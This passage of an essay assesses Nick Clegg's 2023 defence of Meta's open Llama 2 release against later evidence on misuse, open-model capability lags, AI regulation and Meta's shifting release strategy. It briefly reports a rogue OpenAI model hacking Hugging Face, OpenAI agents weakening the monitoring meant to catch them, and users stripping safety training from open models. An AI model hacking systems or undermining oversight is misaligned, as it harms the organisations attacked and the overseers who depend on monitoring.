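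4. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used open models for this purpose. Closed models might not be much safer either, because looking for flaws is also legitimate work and a developer would struggle to tell the two apart.
5. Language models could strengthen defenders' existing tools.
6. All this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

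Researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators had made these much easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and the researchers saw no good technical remedy for the generators already released. Openness can clearly cause serious harm, but Llama 2 could not make images.

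Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete as evidence of added risk. They acknowledge that this isn't evidence of safety. One co-author, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta. The paper leaves out scenarios in which AI escapes human control.

The most serious fear was that the models would help people make biological weapons. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research institute RAND tested whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams playing attackers spent up to seven weeks on their plans. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans, and the two groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference. The study was small and covered planning but not laboratory work, so it could have missed a modest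 effect. It does support Clegg's point that a model of Llama 2's generation would not help much to "build a bio weapon".

The American government reached a similarly cautious position. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but also too little to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against defined warning signs, and be ready to act. This was close to Clegg's "different response", except that the government would actively monitor whether a response was needed.

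In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early 13B Llama model to answer military questions and process intelligence (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). Meta replied that its rules prohibited such use, and that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Meta was probably right that the model had little military value, but the case showed that Meta could not enforce its rules.

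Criminals used altered Llama models too. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues studied 212 malicious services built on language models and found an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 among the models behind them. Other services ran on OpenAI's closed models, so the criminals did not depend on open weights. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian influence network was generating articles for fake news sites with uncensored models based on Llama 3. The network ran the models itself, so no AI company could cut it off.

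This record is probably incomplete, because nobody monitors copies that people run privately, but a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear explosion would have been noticed, and none occurred. Clegg was right that Hall's comparison with a "template to build a nuclear bomb" was hyperbole as a prediction of Llama 2's effects. The comparison was a better description of Meta's decision, because released weights are like a published template in that nobody can withdraw them. Her question about what people would do with the open versions was also relevant, since the known cases involved military research, crime and propaganda.

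### Stronger models

Llama 2's safety record depends heavily on its limited abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, its label for models that could help novices cause severe harm. Both companies acted as a precaution and had not shown that their models had this effect. But two years after Clegg's interview, two leading developers could no longer describe their best models as he had described Llama 2.

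They responded by monitoring conversations, blocking dangerous answers and banning users. These measures require control over access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses such options when it releases the weights. An open model with the same abilities would have to rely mostly on its safety training, which users can often remove easily.

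Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These copies still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. This test was more relevant than Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2, in which testers tried to get harmful answers from the unmodified model.

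But the comparison with other open models overlooks cumulative risk. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, each release adds little risk while the total keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, recognised that open weights benefit research and people with few resources. It also warned that developers cannot recall released weights, that a model's safeguards are easier to remove when its weights are open, and that misuse is harder to trace.

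How soon all this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag in general capability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 sets of tests, found a lag of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. In hacking, AISI found in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate for hacking, from October 2026, as six to seven months.

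The lag is the time society has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, where the developer can still monitor users. If open models were three to ten months behind Claude Opus 4, they reached its general level between August 2025 and March 2026. They may not give the same help with biological weapons, because a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. But with a lag this short, a safety argument based on the weakness of open models holds for only months once closed models become dangerous.

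There is direct evidence on hacking. AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at about half the cost. Neither completed the attack, and the network had no active defenders. But safeguards hardly hindered the open models AISI tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

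In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This differs from finding an unknown flaw, because a fix shows an attacker where to look. The result still undermines the assumption behind the 2024 "low" risk rating, that better models would not shift the balance much towards attackers.

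Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because the developers had already repaired the flaws but the attacks still worked on users who had not yet received the update.

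## Whether there was time for guardrails, and what Meta and Clegg did next

Clegg put no date on his forecast that there was time for the guardrails to develop, so here a guardrail counts as in time if it works before the dangerous ability arrives. This takes a rule that binds developers, since competitors could otherwise leave out a good safeguard. It also takes a safeguard that meets the rule, since a law ordering companies to keep control of their agents achieves little if nobody knows how to do it.

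### Rules from Bletchley to New York

The table lists the main steps after Clegg's interview. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes the two state laws.

| Date | Step | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Nothing binding. 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and several companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models. |
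| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies that sign promise to publish a safety framework, define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that level. There is no penalty for breaking the promise. |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Document the model, summarise its training data and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the largest ones, must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. |
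| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. |

This record partly supports Clegg. In July 2023 neither the EU nor any American state had a law in force for the most capable models, but two and a half years later both the EU and California did. The Seoul promises also had some effect, as companies published frameworks describing when they would withhold a model. When Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, it released the model with stricter protections already in place.

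The legal duties began after Anthropic made its judgement in May 2025 and OpenAI made a similar one in July. The EU's duties began in August, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later, and California's law took effect in January 2026. A delay of a few months matters more for open models than for closed ones, because only the developers of closed models can add protections after release.

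The laws also leave a lot to the companies. They mainly require developers to assess risks, publish their plans and report incidents, and none of them defines how much risk is too much. In a comparison of company safety policies, METR (2025) noted no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. METR later wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, in which a developer identifies risks, analyses them and applies its own criteria for accepting them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025.

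A published framework also does not guarantee a working safeguard. Reuters reported, in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. It also mentioned recent security incidents involving models from Anthropic and Meta. All three companies had safety frameworks by then. OpenAI's agents had also weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour.

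Some of the delay came from political choices rather than the speed of the technology. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. Meta and other companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. So Clegg may have been right that there was time, even though governments and companies, including Meta, did not use all of it.

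By late 2026 the British government thought that time was running short. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), set out four guardrails he wanted countries to accept:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
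2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second already has some legal force in Europe and California. The first is the one that bears on the existential warnings Clegg was answering, and it depends on technical methods as well as law. Burnham said AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. He also said models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. He had a political reason to stress the urgency, since Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency and he wanted members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact was still a proposal, and the AI Security Institute had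 not yet published the standards that countries would discuss.

Clegg's forecast has held up better for some dangers than for others. The binding rules on AI help with weapons and hacking were weak and came after the first warning signs. Guardrails against AI escaping human control are still missing, but that danger is mostly in the future, and there may still be time to build them.

### Meta's "different response"

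Clegg also said that a different response might be needed if much more powerful AI began to look likely. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, predicted in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be using "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. By then, Meta's response had changed several times.

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models are safer because more people can inspect them, and that large institutions with more computing power could use them to counter attackers. His business reasons were that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and that he did not want it to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

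Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, shortly after Clegg left, to keep the promise it had made at Seoul. The framework specified when Meta would respond differently, which Clegg's argument had not done. It assigns each advanced model to one of three levels, after considering how attackers might use the model to cause a catastrophe (Meta, 2025).

| Level | Test | Meta's response |
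|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a step that could lead to a catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |
| High | The model would help significantly with such a step, but would not enable it | Do not release, and try to reduce the risk |
| Moderate | The model would not help significantly | Release |

The catastrophes are large-scale cyberattacks and fraud, and the spread of chemical or biological weapons. One example is a model that carries out an entire break-in of a fully updated, well-protected company network for far less than criminals would charge. Another is a model that lets small groups with little skill carry out complex biological laboratory work.

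Clegg had said that warnings about autonomy would deserve an answer when the technology got closer, but the list in Meta's first formal answer does not include a model acting on its own aims. Meta included only outcomes that it considered plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. It mentioned that deception by a model could make tests unreliable and that automated AI research could make a model more capable, but neither could block a release by itself.

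The test for the "high" level can also miss the cumulative risk from a series of open models. Researchers measure how much a model helps by comparing people who use it with people who have only existing resources. Meta's definition of those resources includes "existing AI models", so each release can raise the baseline for the next one. The test for the "critical" level has a similar weakness, since a model counts as uniquely enabling an attack only if the attack would not happen without that particular model.

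Meta acknowledged that it had no reliable numerical measure of how much help is significant. It consulted outside experts when it saw fit, but its own senior managers made the final decision.

In a letter on "personal superintelligence" published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The tone was clearly different from that of the essay of the year before. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised open models would follow.

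In August, Meta released the 30 billion weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it came with a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to open its newest and strongest model, Muse Spark 1.3, but still planned to open version 1.2.

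The promised weights came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because its weights were open, and that the model met the thresholds for release in a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the same post Meta recommended software for training the model further, though users can also remove safety training this way. Meta published detailed safety results in a model card alongside the weights but said the full evaluation report would come "soon", so outsiders could not study it until after the release had become irreversible.

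By autumn 2026, Meta was releasing the weights of smaller or slightly older models and withholding those of its newest one, at least for a time. A cautious developer might do this to see how people misuse a model before releasing it for good, and Meta had shown such caution in 2023 when it held back VoiceBox. But a company would also do this to protect its best product from competitors.

The commercial motives are easier to document. Llama had a middling reception, and critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained test answers, which a former Meta executive denied. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. After investing that much, Meta had good reason not to give the results away. Investors seemed to approve, as Meta's shares rose 6%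 when the closed Muse Spark came out.

Meta also had business reasons for returning to open weights. Chinese companies led in open models, and customers were worried about the cost of closed ones. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also wanted American officials to reconsider their opposition to "distillation", training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This would help a company that was behind its rivals. The EU's AI Act gives another reason to treat small and large models differently, because it exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

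Zuckerberg's account of safety had changed again by August. He described "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few should control it. If he is right, the case for releasing models widely gets stronger as they become more powerful. Clegg had suggested in 2023 that greater power might justify tighter control, so Zuckerberg's "different response" is partly the opposite of what Clegg suggested.

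Safety may still have played a part in Meta's decisions. If Meta withheld a model because of its framework, despite strong commercial reasons to open it, that would be good evidence that the framework works. Without such a case, or internal records of a decision, the pattern of releases is not enough to determine which motive was decisive.

### Clegg after July 2023

Clegg was still at Meta when he attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that, on the eve of the summit, he compared fears about AI to the "moral panic" over video games, radio and the bicycle. He accused critics of competing to produce the most outlandish theories. He also recalled predictions that automation would leave no truck drivers by then, when America had a shortage of them. The trucking forecast was a fair example of hype,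 but one failed prediction about AI is weak evidence against others, and forecasters soon underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and software.

Clegg left Meta at the start of 2025 and published a book, *How to Save the Internet*, that September. In an interview about the book, he told Thought Economics that he hoped America, India and Europe would reach a basic understanding on guardrails, including rules for the training and transparency of the large models that other products depend on. He also called the view that all regulation holds back innovation "ludicrous".

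In October 2025 Clegg told CNBC that the chance of a market correction was "pretty high" and challenged the idea of artificial superintelligence. Newsio (2025) reposted CNBC's article, and Asianet Newsable also reported his scepticism about large language models. His market warning is separate from his doubts about the technology, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

Clegg expanded on his doubts about language models in spring 2026. In City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, he said he expected more from "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. He thought a language model could talk to a household robot's owner but would "smash up the furniture" if it steered the robot. This criticism is more specific than "auto-fill tools", and the mathematical results of 2026 are little evidence against it.

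He still supported open models, but for a different reason. In 2023 he had stressed that outsiders could find flaws in them. Now he wanted Britain to depend less on American companies, and he said the leading open models were all Chinese. He "would not be particularly squeamish" about using them, because people could run them on British computers and customise them, even if the original versions gave poor answers about Tiananmen Square. Users who can customise a model can also remove its safeguards, which was a greater risk in 2026 than it had been with Llama 2.

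Clegg had financial interests on several sides of these questions. In July 2023 he was speaking for Meta, which released Llama 2. By 2026 he was a general partner at Hiro Capital, an investment firm, and had put money into a Paris laboratory that LeCun was setting up to work on AI beyond language models. *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* (Dunn, 2026) reported that he had also joined the boards of Nscale, a data-centre company, and Efekta, which sells AI teaching software. The laboratory stands to gain if language models disappoint, while Nscale would benefit from continued growth in demand for AI.

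These interests are a reason to check his claims, but they do not show that the claims are false. Meta was paying Clegg when he said Llama 2 was safer than other open models, and independent tests largely supported him for the conversational versions. The same caution applies to his opponents. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, suggested in 2023 that large companies were warning about AI to avoid competing with open models. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat. Commercial motives therefore do not explain everyone's warnings, though this does not show that the warnings are correct.

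Clegg's view moved furthest on self-regulation. At a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, he said that companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years, and that leaving safety to voluntary action was "not going to work". Constantin (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* that he wanted basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company. In 2023 he had agreed that AI needed regulation, but his 2026 remarks more clearly answered Hall's earlier question about whether the industry could be trusted to regulate itself.

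He remained wary of stricter controls. His standards would not necessarily include testing before release, and in 2023 he had seen no need for special licences. He called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because officials had drafted it before ChatGPT and legislators then added rules for generative AI instead of asking whether they needed a different law. He also gave political reasons for his new position, citing the concentration of power in a few hands and public anger, which he saw in the cancellation of American data-centre projects. He did not say the models themselves had become dangerous.

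Clegg's view of existential risk had hardly changed. Three years after calling Hall's nuclear comparison "complete hyperbole", he described technology leaders' warnings as "apocalyptic hyperbole" in October 2026, and said it was "just nonsense" that AI would become a Terminator-like robot that would "zap us all" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). Dismissing the Terminator is easy, but it does not answer Burnham's warning a month later about software that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

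Clegg does not appear to have publicly defended or withdrawn the phrase "quite stupid" since. Hogg repeated it in November 2023 and applied it to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as the headline writers had that July.
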